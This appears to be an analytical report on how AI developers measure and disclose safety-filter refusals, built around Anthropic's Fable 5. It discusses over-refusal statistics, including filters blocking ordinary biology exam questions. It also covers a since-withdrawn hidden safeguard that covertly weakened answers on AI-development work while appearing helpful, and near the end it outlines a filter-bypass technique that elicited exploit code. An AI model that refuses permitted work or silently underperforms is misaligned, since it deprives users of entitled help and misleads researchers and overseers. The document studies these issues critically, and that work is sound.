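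Fable 5 refused 0.01% of the prompts when Anthropic sent them through its programming interface (API) without a system prompt. With a near-final version of the Claude.ai system prompt, it refused 0.49% (± 0.07 percentage points). If that margin is an ordinary 95% interval, the test had about 38,000 graded responses, including roughly 190 refusals. At the API rate, the same number of responses would include about four refusals. With a sample that large, the difference between the two rates is unlikely to be due to chance.

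The system prompt therefore accounts for nearly all the refusals in this test. On Anthropic's matching set of harmful requests, it also reduced the share of responses that helped with the harm from 3.06% to 1.49%. The new wording on illegal drugs probably caused some of the extra refusals, though Anthropic doesn't attribute them to it. The card gives separate refusal rates on Claude.ai for three sensitive areas: 0.45% for suicide and self-harm, 0.12% for child safety and 0.02% for disordered eating. All three are below the overall rate, so refusals are presumably more common in other areas.

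The filters' effect is much harder to see. Through the API, Mythos 5, the same model without those filters, refused 0.03% of the prompts, which is statistically indistinguishable from Fable 5's 0.01%. Filters can add blocks but can't make the model more willing to answer, so either they rarely triggered on these prompts or the scoring didn't count the times they did.

### 120 exam questions

An independent tester got a very different result in June 2026, reported in *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*. The tester gave Fable 5 the first 15 questions from each of eight subjects in MMLU, a widely used benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. The tester sent each question in a separate Claude Code session, with an instruction to reply with only the letter of the answer. They then gave Opus 4.8 the same 120 questions.

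Fable 5's filters blocked 43 of the 120 questions, while Opus 4.8 answered all of them. All 43 were about biology, chemistry or medicine. They included questions about natural selection in giraffes, how cells use energy from electrons, and how long the body takes to restore an energy store in muscle after hard exercise.

For counts this small, the simple interval formula in the previous section fails. It would give 15 blocks out of 15 a margin of error of zero. The Wilson interval handles such cases better. For an observed share p of n questions, with z = 1.96, it is:

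(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Applied to the results, it gives these ranges:

| Subject | Blocked by Fable 5's filters | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-school mathematics, philosophy, econometrics | 0 of 45 | 0–8% |
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 | 80–100% |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 | 36–80% |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 | 30–75% |
| Virology | 11 of 15 | 48–89% |
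| Computer security | 0 of 15 | 0–20% |
| All | 43 of 120 | 28–45% |

Even the low end of the range for high-school biology is a very high rate of blocking for schoolwork. The comparison with Opus is also stronger than the small sample suggests, because both models got the same questions. Opus answered 43 questions that Fable 5 did not, and the reverse never happened. If the two products were equally likely to fail, the chance of a result this one-sided would be about one in four trillion.

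Opus is a different model, so this comparison doesn't prove that the filters were responsible rather than Fable 5 itself. But Fable 5 is unlikely to have refused, because Mythos 5 almost never refused harmless prompts in Anthropic's own test, and Claude Code returned an error message that the request appeared to violate the usage policy.

The overall figure of 36% needs more careful interpretation because it depends on the tester's choice of subjects. Most of the eight subjects were close to a restricted area. A random selection from all of MMLU, which also covers law, history and many other subjects, would probably have given a much lower rate. But the result doesn't depend on counting virology as harmless. Without virology and computer security, the two subjects the tester expected the filters to target, the filters blocked 32 of 90 questions, also 36%.

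The evidence is weaker for the tester's first finding, that the filter blocked school biology more often than virology. If the filter treated the two subjects alike, a gap at least as large as 15 against 11 would still appear about 10% of the time. A safer conclusion is that the filter did not reliably let school biology through, which is a problem in itself.

The computer security result should not reassure a security firm much either, because exam questions cover concepts, while the cybersecurity filter mainly targets practical work such as writing exploits. Questions that call for more practical knowledge may be blocked much more often. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI safeguards, later ran an automated attacker against Fable 5.1 with 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions. According to Anthropic, the attacker got useful information on only two of the dual-use questions and none of the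 harmful ones.

The exam test was also limited to one version of one client at one time, and the tester is little known. It used the first 15 questions in each subject instead of a random sample. It asked for only a single letter, which left the classifier almost no answer to check, so it can't show how often the classifier would block the longer explanations students usually want. Anthropic has narrowed the biology filter since June, so the figures probably overstate how often it blocks school biology now.

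### How both results can hold

The two tests used different prompts. Anthropic's set covers subjects that are sensitive under its usage policy, such as self-harm and child safety, and many of these are unrelated to Fable 5's filters for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The exam questions are not sensitive, but three of their eight subjects are ordinary biology, chemistry and medicine. A filter that reacts to biology could block most questions in those three subjects while blocking almost none of Anthropic's prompts.

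The tests probably also differ in how they count fallback. Claude Code returned blocks to the exam tester as errors, so each one counted as unanswered. In Anthropic's test, the switch to Opus was active. Anthropic does not explain how it scored a prompt that Fable 5's filter blocked and Opus then answered, but judging by its figures, it probably counted the prompt as answered. Its multi-turn tests cover biological weapons, so the 16 policy areas probably do too. If one-sixteenth of the harmless prompts were in this area and the filter blocked one in ten of those, counting the blocks as refusals would give an over-refusal rate of about 0.6%, roughly 60 times the published figure. The filter probably blocked more than one in ten, since at launch it was blocking almost every biology query.

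This is an inference, and the prompt set might contain very little biology. Either way, the 0.01% figure provides almost no evidence about how often the biology filter blocked harmless questions.

The exam results show how much scoring can change the over-refusal rate for the same filter and questions. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions, including the 43 that Fable 5's filters blocked. If Opus had received each blocked question and answered it as it did in the comparison run, the strict over-refusal rate would have been 36% and the lenient rate 0%.

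A block can also affect more than one answer. The exam tester warns that when several AI agents share a job, one such error can stop the whole job. In a product with automatic fallback, the job would continue, but a weaker model would do part of it. An over-refusal rate measures neither effect, so testers of products for programmers should also record whether the whole task was finished.

### Later Anthropic cards

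Anthropic's next cards kept the same 16 areas and seven languages but changed the configuration tested. In the July card for Opus 5, Anthropic reports results "without the additional safeguards we apply in production, such as real-time probes". The September card for Fable 5.1 does the same. The harmless-prompt test in those cards therefore covers the model and the system prompt but not the filters.

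| Model | Date of card | Filters during the test | API, no system prompt | Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | On, with fallback | 0.01% | 0.49% |
| Opus 5 | July 2026 | Off | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | Off | 0% | 0.34% |

The last column of the table suggests that the model itself, with its system prompt, has become less likely to refuse harmless requests. In the September card, Anthropic gives Fable 5's rate on Claude.ai as 0.59%, and sampling error wouldn't easily explain the drop to 0.34% for Fable 5.1. The table doesn't show whether Fable 5.1 blocks fewer harmless requests than Fable 5, because the last two rows exclude blocks.

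Fable 5's refusal rate on harmless prompts rose from 0.49% to 0.59% between cards without a new release of the model. Anthropic attributes such differences to routine updates to its evaluations. The increase was larger for harmless child-safety prompts, from 0.12% in June to 0.45% in September. Comparing two models within one card is therefore more reliable than comparing figures from different cards.

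Developers can test the model without its filters to see whether training has made it too cautious, and the result won't change each time someone adjusts a filter. Programmers who write their own system prompts can also use the API column as a baseline. But this test misses refusals caused by the filters, which were probably the main reason harmless requests went unanswered in Fable 5.

### Testing the cybersecurity filter on defensive work

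In the same two cards, Anthropic reports separate tests of the cybersecurity filter with the safeguards on. The prompts come from real traffic instead of being written for the tests, which makes them more realistic than exam questions.

The secure coding test starts with a sample of cybersecurity-related traffic to Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. A language model picks out the sessions that are purely defensive, such as fixing a known vulnerability, responding to an attack or setting up a system securely. Anthropic then compares how often each product's filters block this work. It reports that Fable 5.1's filters block significantly less of it than Fable 5's, but more than those of Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.

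Results on defensive coding are a useful check on the harmless-prompt figures. In the September card, Sonnet 5 has the highest over-refusal rate of the models listed, at 1.54% on Claude.ai, and Fable 5.1 has the lowest. But on defensive coding with filters on, Fable 5.1 does worse than Sonnet 5. A programmer who chose between them using only the over-refusal table could easily pick the one that interrupts more of their work.

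Refusals of harmless requests also vary by task within a single model. In its Sonnet 5 card, Anthropic reports that on cybersecurity tests in Claude Code, the model refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones.

Another test covers searches for vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could exploit. Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 allow searches in source code, the version of a program that its developers work on, but block searches in compiled binaries, the version that users run. Anthropic chose this rule because defenders usually have the source code and attackers often don't. Both products block much less defensive vulnerability work than Fable 5 did. Fable 5.1 blocks slightly less than Opus 5 did at launch, but Anthropic says the difference is probably noise.

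Part of this improvement comes from a change in policy. Fable 5's filters were meant to block searches for vulnerabilities in source code, and the newer ones are not. Fewer blocks on such searches help programmers, but they don't show that the classifier has become more accurate. The secure-coding test is better evidence of greater accuracy, because Anthropic already classed secure coding as benign.

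A filter can also block less because it misses more harmful requests, so Anthropic measures recall, the share of harmful examples that the filter catches. Anthropic found that Opus 5's classifiers had nearly the same recall as Fable 5's while blocking significantly less defensive coding. Opus 5 also resisted an automated attacker about as well as Fable 5 did. On these tests, some of Fable 5's blocking of defensive work therefore added little protection. That conclusion is less certain for attacks that the tests don't include, since the safety margin exists partly to catch those. Fable 5.1's classifiers caught every harmful example, so the recall test is now too easy to detect further improvement.

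The way Anthropic selected the sessions could bias the rates. Anthropic took the vulnerability sample from traffic that its monitoring probes had picked out. If those probes resemble the first stage of the filter, the sample probably contains too many sessions that the filter would flag, and the block rates would be higher than for vulnerability work in general. The block rates for secure coding could be too low, because people whose work the filters on Opus 4.7 and 4.8 kept blocking may have stopped using those models for it. The language model that labels the sessions could also distort the rates, because a correct block counts as an error if the model labels an attacker's session as defensive.

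These problems affect the rates themselves more than comparisons between products, because every product is tested on the same sessions. Anthropic could reduce them by having security professionals check a sample of the labels and by publishing results for different kinds of defensive work. The card's chapter on chemical and biological risks has no matching section on filter coverage, which is unfortunate because the problem showed up in biology when exam questions were used as the test.

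### What OpenAI and Google report

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also covers tests on harmless prompts with the filters off. OpenAI says it runs its evaluations without system-level safeguards to make sure the model's own behavior meets its standards. A chart plots how safely each model handles harmful requests against how helpful it is on legitimate ones. Astra does better than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 on at least one axis and no worse on the other.

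Showing both axes together is a good idea because a developer then can't make a model look better just by having it refuse less or more. OpenAI also reports that Astra is less likely to add excessive or judgmental caveats. A reply full of warnings can be nearly as unhelpful as no reply, but a simple over-refusal rate would count it as a success.

OpenAI built its main safety benchmarks from difficult conversations in real use, choosing cases where its existing models weren't yet giving ideal responses, and it warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic. Anthropic's prompts are sensitive but apparently much easier, so differences between the two companies' percentages would mostly reflect differences in the prompts.

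Google has published less data for comparison. Its November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro reported unjustified refusals only as a change from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Readers could tell whether the newer model did better or worse, but not how often either model refused without justification.

A single over-refusal rate may also hide differences between users. OpenAI trained Astra so that the company can have it refuse more dual-use requests from people flagged as potentially high risk. Users whom OpenAI knows or predicts to be under 18 face stricter limits on some subjects, and another safeguard combines safety signals from several conversations. A tester with a new adult account would not encounter any of these safeguards. To measure the effect on a security researcher whom OpenAI has wrongly flagged, for example, a tester would have to send the same harmless prompts from flagged and unflagged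 accounts. OpenAI could arrange this much more easily than an outsider could.

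## Telling users when a filter has acted

Testers can count blocks only if the product shows when they happen, and ordinary users need the same information. Suppose a programmer asks Claude Fable 5 to tidy up a firewall log and gets a poor answer. If she knows that the cybersecurity filter fired and that Opus 4.8 wrote the answer, she can remove the log from the conversation, switch to another model or complain to Anthropic. Otherwise she may waste time looking for a mistake in her own work.

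To make that choice, a user needs to know that a filter acted, which category of classifier fired, which model answered, what the company charged and how to object. Anthropic provides more of this information in some products than in others.

### Notices in Fable 5's products

In the apps, the user sees a notice that the model has switched, and the answer is labeled with the name of the model that wrote it. Anthropic describes this notice on its help page without mentioning a category. It asks users to report blocks that seem unrelated to the restricted subjects, but this is hard to judge without knowing which classifier fired, especially if a file or search result triggered it.

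Programmers who use the API get more detail. The API returns a short explanation for a blocked request and, in most cases, a code for the category. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists five codes, two more than the guide Bricken and colleagues published on launch day.

| Code | Subject of the blocked request | In the launch-day guide | Charged if blocked before any output, as of September 2026 |
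|---|---|---|---|
| cyber | Malware, exploits and other cyberattacks | Yes | No |
| bio | Biological harm, such as dangerous lab methods | Yes | Yes |
| reasoning_extraction | Getting the model to write out its internal reasoning | Yes | Yes |
| frontier_llm | Development of competing AI models | No | Yes |
| general_harms | Other areas of the usage policy | No | No |

At launch, Anthropic did not charge for any of these blocks if they came before any output. It now charges for some, so a programmer needs the code to understand the bill. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, an essay by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, gives the launch price as $10 per million input tokens. At that price, a blocked biology question sent with 100,000 tokens of documents would cost $1, before any discount for repeated text, and return no answer.

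A programmer can still overlook a block. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* warns that a refusal arrives as a successful response, so software that checks only for errors will miss it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes how this affects researchers who use Inspect, its tool for testing AI models. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* says that a refused task usually scores zero by default, which looks the same as a task that the model attempted and failed. Testers can change a setting so that a refusal counts as an error.

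The notices for programmers who turn on fallback have also improved since launch. At first, the marker in the response named the two models but not the category that caused the switch. Bricken and colleagues described a retry before any output as "invisible" in streaming, where the answer appears piece by piece, although the usage record still showed it. According to Anthropic's later documentation, such a response starts with a marker that includes the category. UK AISI still describes the category as missing on its page, and warns that Inspect therefore underestimates the cost of some blocked requests.

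The system card describes a third arrangement, used in some Claude interfaces, where fallback is automatic, nobody can turn it off, and the software emits a session event each time. An administrator who reads the logs can see these events, but a person using the product may never look there. API notices have a similar gap because they go to the business that built the product. Its customers find out about a switch only if the business decides to tell them.

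Appeals are the weakest part. Anthropic's help pages describe no process for having someone review and reverse a single block. A blocked user can edit the message and try again, accept the weaker model's answer, or send feedback, which may narrow the filter for later users. People who are blocked repeatedly can apply for broader access. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* directs security professionals to one verification program and life sciences organizations to another. Both programs are for specialists whose work regularly sets off the filters, so a high-school student with a blocked biology question would presumably qualify for neither.

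### The hidden safeguard on AI development

The launch-day guide had no code for frontier AI development because Anthropic's safeguard for that subject weakened answers instead of blocking them. Anthropic wrote in the original system card of June 9 that the safeguard would "not be visible to the user" and that Fable 5 would not fall back to another model (quoted in Willison, 2026, *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*).

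The passage listed prompt modification, steering vectors and parameter-efficient fine-tuning as ways of limiting the model's effectiveness. Steering vectors are sets of numbers added to the model's activations to push its behavior in a chosen direction, and parameter-efficient fine-tuning adjusts only a small number of weights. The targets included work on pretraining pipelines (the software for the first and largest stage of training a model), systems that spread training over many computers, and AI chip design. The passage also included an estimate that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

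In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi also quotes Anthropic's statement that Claude would "still respond helpfully to user requests". This was part of the problem for users whose requests the classifier had flagged by mistake, because the weakened answer would have looked like an honest attempt.

Anthropic's stated reason was that Fable 5 could speed up other developers' work on powerful AI systems that might lack comparable safeguards. Anthropic's terms of service already prohibited using Claude to build competing models, but the company argued that a technical safeguard would avoid helping those most willing to break the terms.

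*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that objections began within hours. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, joked that the model would refuse to help with cancer research and then become "a bit dumb" about the AI side of Alzheimer's research. The safeguard probably wasn't meant to cover the Alzheimer's example, because Anthropic said it targeted only frontier language models, but without notices a medical researcher had no way to check that.

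In his essay, Lambert accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use visible filters on cybersecurity and biology, though he found them frustrating, and asked why it hadn't built the same kind for AI research. He argued that a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him is misaligned, and said he could no longer trust Fable 5 in his own field. He also suspected that Anthropic treated AI research differently to protect its market position.

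Other critics objected to the secrecy and to the restriction itself, and notifying users addresses only the secrecy. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, complained that Anthropic would use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same, and so increase its power over them.

Anthropic changed the policy within about two days. It apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff" and announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and that programmers using the API would also see a reason. It revised the system card on June 11 and recorded the change in the card's change log. In a note added to his essay, Lambert praised the quick reversal but wrote that it did not fully repair the broken trust. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the end of the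 secrecy and said that dropping the whole category of refusals would be much better.

### Was there a good case for hiding it?

Willison also reproduced Anthropic's explanation for choosing a hidden safeguard. Users can probe a visible safeguard by rewording a request until the notice stops appearing, so the developer has to make the safeguard robust, which takes time. Anthropic said it could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly, with very few false positives, and release it sooner.

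The point about probing is correct and applies to every notice to some degree. But Anthropic had already said publicly that the safeguard existed, which subjects it covered and what methods it might use. The companies Anthropic most wanted to stop were also well placed to detect the safeguard. AI developers routinely measure whether training code works and how fast it runs, so they could give Fable 5 and a competing model the same tasks and compare the results. This would take much longer than reading a notice, so secrecy offered some protection, though probably least against the largest competitors.

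Anthropic was probably right that the hidden version could be narrower, at least at first, since it expected more false positives after switching to the visible one. By September, however, frontier AI development was among the categories with its lowest false-positive rates. The hidden version may still have been more precise, but within three months the visible one had apparently become fairly accurate compared with Anthropic's other filters.

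The argument about speed looks weaker in hindsight. Anthropic said it would start using visible fallback for these requests in the same week as the launch. It probably moved that quickly partly by accepting more false positives and reusing a fallback system it had already built for the other filters. Both options were available before June 9, so waiting for a visible version might have delayed the release by only days.

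But hiding the safeguard also harms users. An engineer who gets slow or faulty training code from a weakened model may run it on expensive hardware and then look for the fault in her own setup. If she had been notified, she could have switched to another model straight away. Anthropic reports that early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures, which a user could easily have mistaken for an ordinary bug. Because the hidden version didn't switch models, users presumably paid Fable 5's full price, about twice that of Opus, for the weakened answers.

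Users also have reason to doubt many more answers than the safeguard affects. Suppose that 10% of Fable 5's answers about training code are poor for ordinary reasons and that the safeguard spoils another 1%. Only one poor answer in 11 is then due to the safeguard, but the engineer has to wonder about all 11. An estimate that the safeguard affects 0.03% of traffic does not account for this doubt.

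Undisclosed filtering also makes research less reliable. A scientist who tested Fable 5 on AI development tasks would have measured an unknown mixture of the full model and the weakened one. Another team that repeated the test after Anthropic adjusted the safeguard could get a different score without knowing why. Both teams might also underestimate how much AI can speed up AI research, the risk Anthropic gave as its reason for the safeguard. Together, these harms seem larger than the benefit of slowing probing by a few well-equipped competitors.

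### Rerouting at OpenAI

OpenAI faced a similar complaint nine months earlier. On September 2, 2025, it announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, which spends longer on a question before answering. OpenAI said this would happen whichever model the user had selected.

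Later that month, paying subscribers complained that ChatGPT was overriding their choice of model. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that OpenAI was testing a "safety routing system" for sensitive and emotional topics. The system routed each message separately, and ChatGPT would tell users which model was active "when asked". The Decoder noted that these topics went beyond the acute distress described in the original announcement. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, users couldn't turn the routing off, and it wasn't very clear when a switch had happened.

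Letting users ask which model answered is a poor substitute for notifying them, because they must first suspect a switch. The system may also send the question to a different model from the one that wrote the earlier answer, so a user who asks "which model are you?" after a strange reply could get a truthful answer that doesn't explain the reply.

OpenAI's routing, which it had announced in advance, had a different purpose from Anthropic's hidden safeguard. It was meant to give better answers to people in distress. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI confirmed that it had rerouted sensitive conversations to safer models. It also estimated that about 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and acknowledged that detecting such rare events requires tolerating some false positives. If the router has the same difficulty,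 many of the people it switches are not in distress. Some of them might prefer the model they chose, especially for fiction or ordinary conversations about feelings, and without a notice they are less likely to report the mistake.

In early 2026, OpenAI also used rerouting for cybersecurity. Its *Cyber Safety* warns that the company may send requests to the older GPT-5.2 if its automated systems flag them, including legitimate work that the systems mistake for an attack. OpenAI expected this to affect a very small share of traffic.

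OpenAI apparently began rerouting users of Codex, its programming tool, before it added notices telling them so. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, a user quotes the company as planning to add notifications throughout Codex so that people would know when it had rerouted them. The same passage says that users could regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex by verifying themselves. Users whose identifiers OpenAI blocks cannot regain access this way, and verification helps other users only if they know they have lost access.

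OpenAI has since made these checks more visible. For certain GPT-5.6 models, it lists a message telling users that a request needs additional safety checks, which may take longer. Users can retry with a faster model, with a warning that it may be less capable. They can therefore choose whether to wait for a possibly better answer, which automatic fallback and silent rerouting don't let them do.

### Disclosure in the card and notice in the product

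Anthropic disclosed its hidden safeguard in a paragraph of a 319-page document. The disclosure helped, because critics found it within hours and Anthropic changed its policy. Without it, outsiders might have taken months to discover the safeguard, or might never have discovered it. But few of the people who use a model will read its system card, and those who do learn only that some answers may be weaker, not whether the answer they are reading is one of them.

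The launch announcement made this worse. In a passage that Lambert quotes, Anthropic promised to tell users whenever a request about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation went to Opus. The promise was accurate for those subjects, but someone who read only the announcement could reasonably have concluded that any answer without a notice came from Fable 5 with its full capabilities.

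Notices also give outsiders data that a card can't provide. The tester who gave 120 exam questions to Fable 5 could count 43 blocks because Claude Code reported each one. Inspect now records the number of fallbacks in every test item, so other researchers can routinely make the same kind of count and repeat it after Anthropic changes a filter. The category codes let them distinguish a change in the biology filter from a change in the cybersecurity filter.

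Recording when a filter has acted helps readers interpret benchmark scores. In Anthropic's results on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of coding tasks in a command-line environment, Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 in 20.9% of trials, far more often than readers would expect from Anthropic's early session figure. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, compared with 88.0% for Mythos 5 and 82.7% for Opus 4.8. The fallbacks are a likely reason Fable 5 scored lower than Mythos 5.

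With a silent intervention, outsiders would have to infer the filter's effect from the quality of the answers. Let p₁ be the success rate of the full model and p₂ the rate with the safeguard on. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about this many tasks for each version:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Suppose the full model completes 80% of AI development tasks and the weakened one completes 70%. If a hidden safeguard acts on every task, a tester needs about 290 tasks per version to detect the drop. If it acts on one task in ten, the overall success rate falls only to 79%, and the tester needs more than 25,000 tasks per version. At that rate, a visible fallback would produce about 30 notices in 300 tasks. The tester of a hidden safeguard would also need an unweakened copy of the model for comparison,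 which members of the public did not have.

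## Recording filter changes after release

A notice shows a user that a filter acted on one request, but not whether the filter acts more often than it did last month. If a programmer's security tool worked in June but keeps stopping in July, she needs to know whether the developer changed the filter. Otherwise she may rewrite code that didn't cause the problem. Researchers who compare test results from different months need the same information.

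The change logs in Anthropic's and OpenAI's system cards mostly record corrections to the cards rather than changes to the filters.

### Changes that need an entry

A useful log has an entry whenever the developer retrains a classifier, moves its threshold, changes its scope, replaces the fallback model, or changes which products the filter covers.

Retraining a filter can shift errors from one group of users to another even if the overall error rate stays the same. Anthropic weights the training data for its cybersecurity classifiers toward long, multi-step tasks because large-scale abuse depends on them. More data of this kind could raise or lower the error rate for programmers who run such tasks without affecting people who use the chat app. A threshold change is simpler to describe because it reduces either missed abuse or wrongly flagged harmless requests and increases the other.

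A scope change alters the policy on what the filter should stop. After Fable 5's return in July, Anthropic published a detailed list of the cybersecurity uses that its classifiers should block or allow, and warned that the list might change. Under this list, Anthropic aims to block searches for vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find, and is more relaxed about those they can. If a competitor releases a stronger model, some searches move from the first group to the second without any edit to the list. A scope entry should therefore name the models used for comparison.

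Replacing the fallback model changes how much a false positive affects the user, even though the false-positive rate stays the same. Anthropic's descriptions of its fallback model are hard to reconcile. It wrote in its August post on biology that blocked requests go to Opus 5, but it wrote in the September card for Fable 5.1 that flagged requests go to the older Opus 4.8 on most interfaces. The September statement comes from the chapter on cybersecurity, so the company may use different fallback models for the two subjects. It would have a reason to, because it argues in the same passage that Fable 5.1 gives attackers nothing beyond what Opus 4.8 does. Alternatively, one of the descriptions may be out of date. A log listing the fallback model for each category would settle the question.

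Filter coverage can vary by product or type of customer. Fable 5 returned on Anthropic's products on July 1 and was due to return later on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. Vetted customers in Anthropic's verification programs get looser filters than the public, so an entry should also state which access levels it applies to.

Some developers adjust their filters too often to record each change separately. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes running automated attacks throughout deployment, and fixing and retesting each reported jailbreak. A developer that works this way could group small fixes into one dated entry, as long as it tests their combined effect. Ten fixes that each add 0.1 percentage points to the false-positive rate would not look worth recording individually, but together they add a full percentage point.

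### Testing the old and new filter on the same prompts

An entry needs error rates on harmless and harmful prompts from before and after the change. For example, a developer that retrains its biology classifier could measure these rates by running the same 1,500 prompts through both versions.

| Invented test | Old filter | New filter |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts blocked | 120 of 1,000 (12%) | 18 of 1,000 (1.8%) |
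| Harmful prompts missed | 5 of 500 (1%) | 20 of 500 (4%) |

The developer could truthfully announce either that it had cut mistaken blocks by 85% or that its filter now misses four times as many harmful requests.

Using the same prompts in both rounds makes the comparison more precise, because only the prompts with different results affect the estimated change. Let b be the number of harmless prompts that only the old filter blocked, c the number that only the new one blocked, and n the number of prompts. The fall in the block rate, with an approximate 95% interval, is:

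(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

If the new filter let through 106 of the prompts that the old one blocked, and blocked four that the old one let through, the share of prompts blocked falls by 10.2 percentage points, with an interval from 8.2 to 12.2. The four new blocks are worth reading individually because they may all concern one subject on which retraining made the filter worse.

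The rise in missed harm, from five misses to 20, is based on far fewer prompts but is still unlikely to be chance. The exact probability depends on how many of the five original misses are also among the 20 later ones. Even if none are, which is the least favorable case for detecting a difference, two equally good filters would show a gap this large only about 0.4% of the time.

Whether the new filter is better depends on how common harmful requests are and how much damage they do. Suppose that 100 out of a million biology requests are harmful and that the test rates hold in live use. The new filter would then block about 102,000 fewer harmless requests and miss three more harmful ones. The change is worthwhile unless a missed harmful request does more than about 34,000 times as much harm as a mistaken block. It therefore seems clearly worthwhile for questions about a known toxin, but it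 could do far more harm than good for requests for help with a pandemic pathogen.

The table's second row also helps show what kind of change the developer made. Raising the old classifier's threshold alone could have produced results like these. If misses had stayed at five while mistaken blocks fell to 18, the classifier itself would have improved. A reader who sees only the first row can't tell a higher threshold from a better classifier.

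A full entry for this invented change might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date and version | September 14, 15:00 UTC: biology filter 4 replaces biology filter 3 |
| Reason | Too many blocks on school and health questions |
| Change | Retrained classifier and new threshold; same scope |
| Configuration | Versions of the main model, system prompt and fallback model, identical in both tests |
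| Products | Apps and API now; cloud services from September 21 |
| Harmless prompts blocked | 120 of 1,000 before, 18 of 1,000 after |
| Harmful prompts missed | 5 of 500 before, 20 of 500 after |
| Test sets | Version of each set, who labeled it, and whether the safety margin counts as harmless |

If each filter has a version number, a researcher can write "Fable 5 with biology filter 3" and other people can tell which product she tested.

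Replaying past traffic can help estimate how often a change affects real users, which test prompts can't show. OpenAI does something similar for its models. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, it took past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this use of their data, had the new model rewrite the last answer, and had software label the results. It forecast, for example, that about 8.6 in every 100,000 turns would violate its harassment policy. When OpenAI checked the method by simulating the older GPT-5.5 on that model's own traffic, the median estimate was off by a factor of 1.2.

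A developer could replay traffic through two versions of a filter in the same way. This would usually take less computing power, since the classifiers can score recorded exchanges. But if the old filter blocked a request, the main model never finished answering it, so the developer would have to generate an answer before the new filter could check it.

### Fable 5's record from June to September

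Anthropic announced several changes to Fable 5's filters in the summer of 2026, along with a suspension unrelated to retuning. The last column of the table shows what the system card's change log contained as of July 22.

| Date | Event | Error rates that Anthropic gave | In the log on July 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Launch, with almost all biology blocked | Fallback in fewer than 5% of sessions | Original card |
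| June 11 | Visible fallback replaces the hidden safeguard on AI development | None | Yes |
| June 12 | Suspension for all users | Not applicable | No |
| July 1 | Return with a new cybersecurity classifier | Blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases; flags more harmless coding requests, with no figure | No |
| August 7 | Announcement of a retrained biology classifier, with fallback to Opus 5 | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | Later than this version |
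| September 1 | Fable 5.1, with revised cybersecurity filters | Charts comparing block rates across models | Separate card |

The June 11 entry is the closest thing in the log to a record of a filter change. In it, Anthropic explains that the safeguard now triggers a fallback to an Opus model, and lists the sections it rewrote. Anthropic does not say when the product itself changed or give error rates. It also replaced most of the original description, keeping only some context on model welfare. The earlier wording survives in quotations by critics such as Willison.

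The other entry, from June 25, corrects the summary of alignment risk from "low" to "very low", repairs a link and fixes the description of a benchmark. By July 22 Anthropic had logged a switch to American spelling but not the cybersecurity classifier it had introduced three weeks earlier. It had announced the classifier on its website, so it would be unfair to accuse it of hiding the change. But a customer who relied on the card would have missed it, and would have had to find and compare separate posts to work out the order of events.

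The suspension interrupted the data on live traffic. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on June 12. The public had used the launch version of the filters for about three days. Any comparison of live traffic in June and July is therefore between three days of use, when many people were trying out a new model, and ordinary use almost three weeks later.

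In September, Anthropic wrote that Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filters produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did "at launch". From July 1, however, users had a version of Fable 5's filters that flagged more routine coding than the launch version. If Anthropic used the launch filters as its baseline, the improvement over what programmers had in July is probably larger than the comparison shows. Its chart captions refer only to "Claude Fable 5", which could mean either version.

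The biology filters raise a similar problem. Anthropic says it deployed Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards that it "deployed with Claude Fable 5". This almost certainly means the August version of the filter, because returning to the June version, which blocked almost all biology, would have undone an improvement Anthropic had announced less than a month earlier. But read literally, the phrase could also mean the June version. A version number would have made clear which one Anthropic meant.

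### The July classifier and the 99% figure

The new cybersecurity classifier was a response to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's filters. Anthropic described the technique in its June statement as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Fable 5 identified several vulnerabilities this way and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

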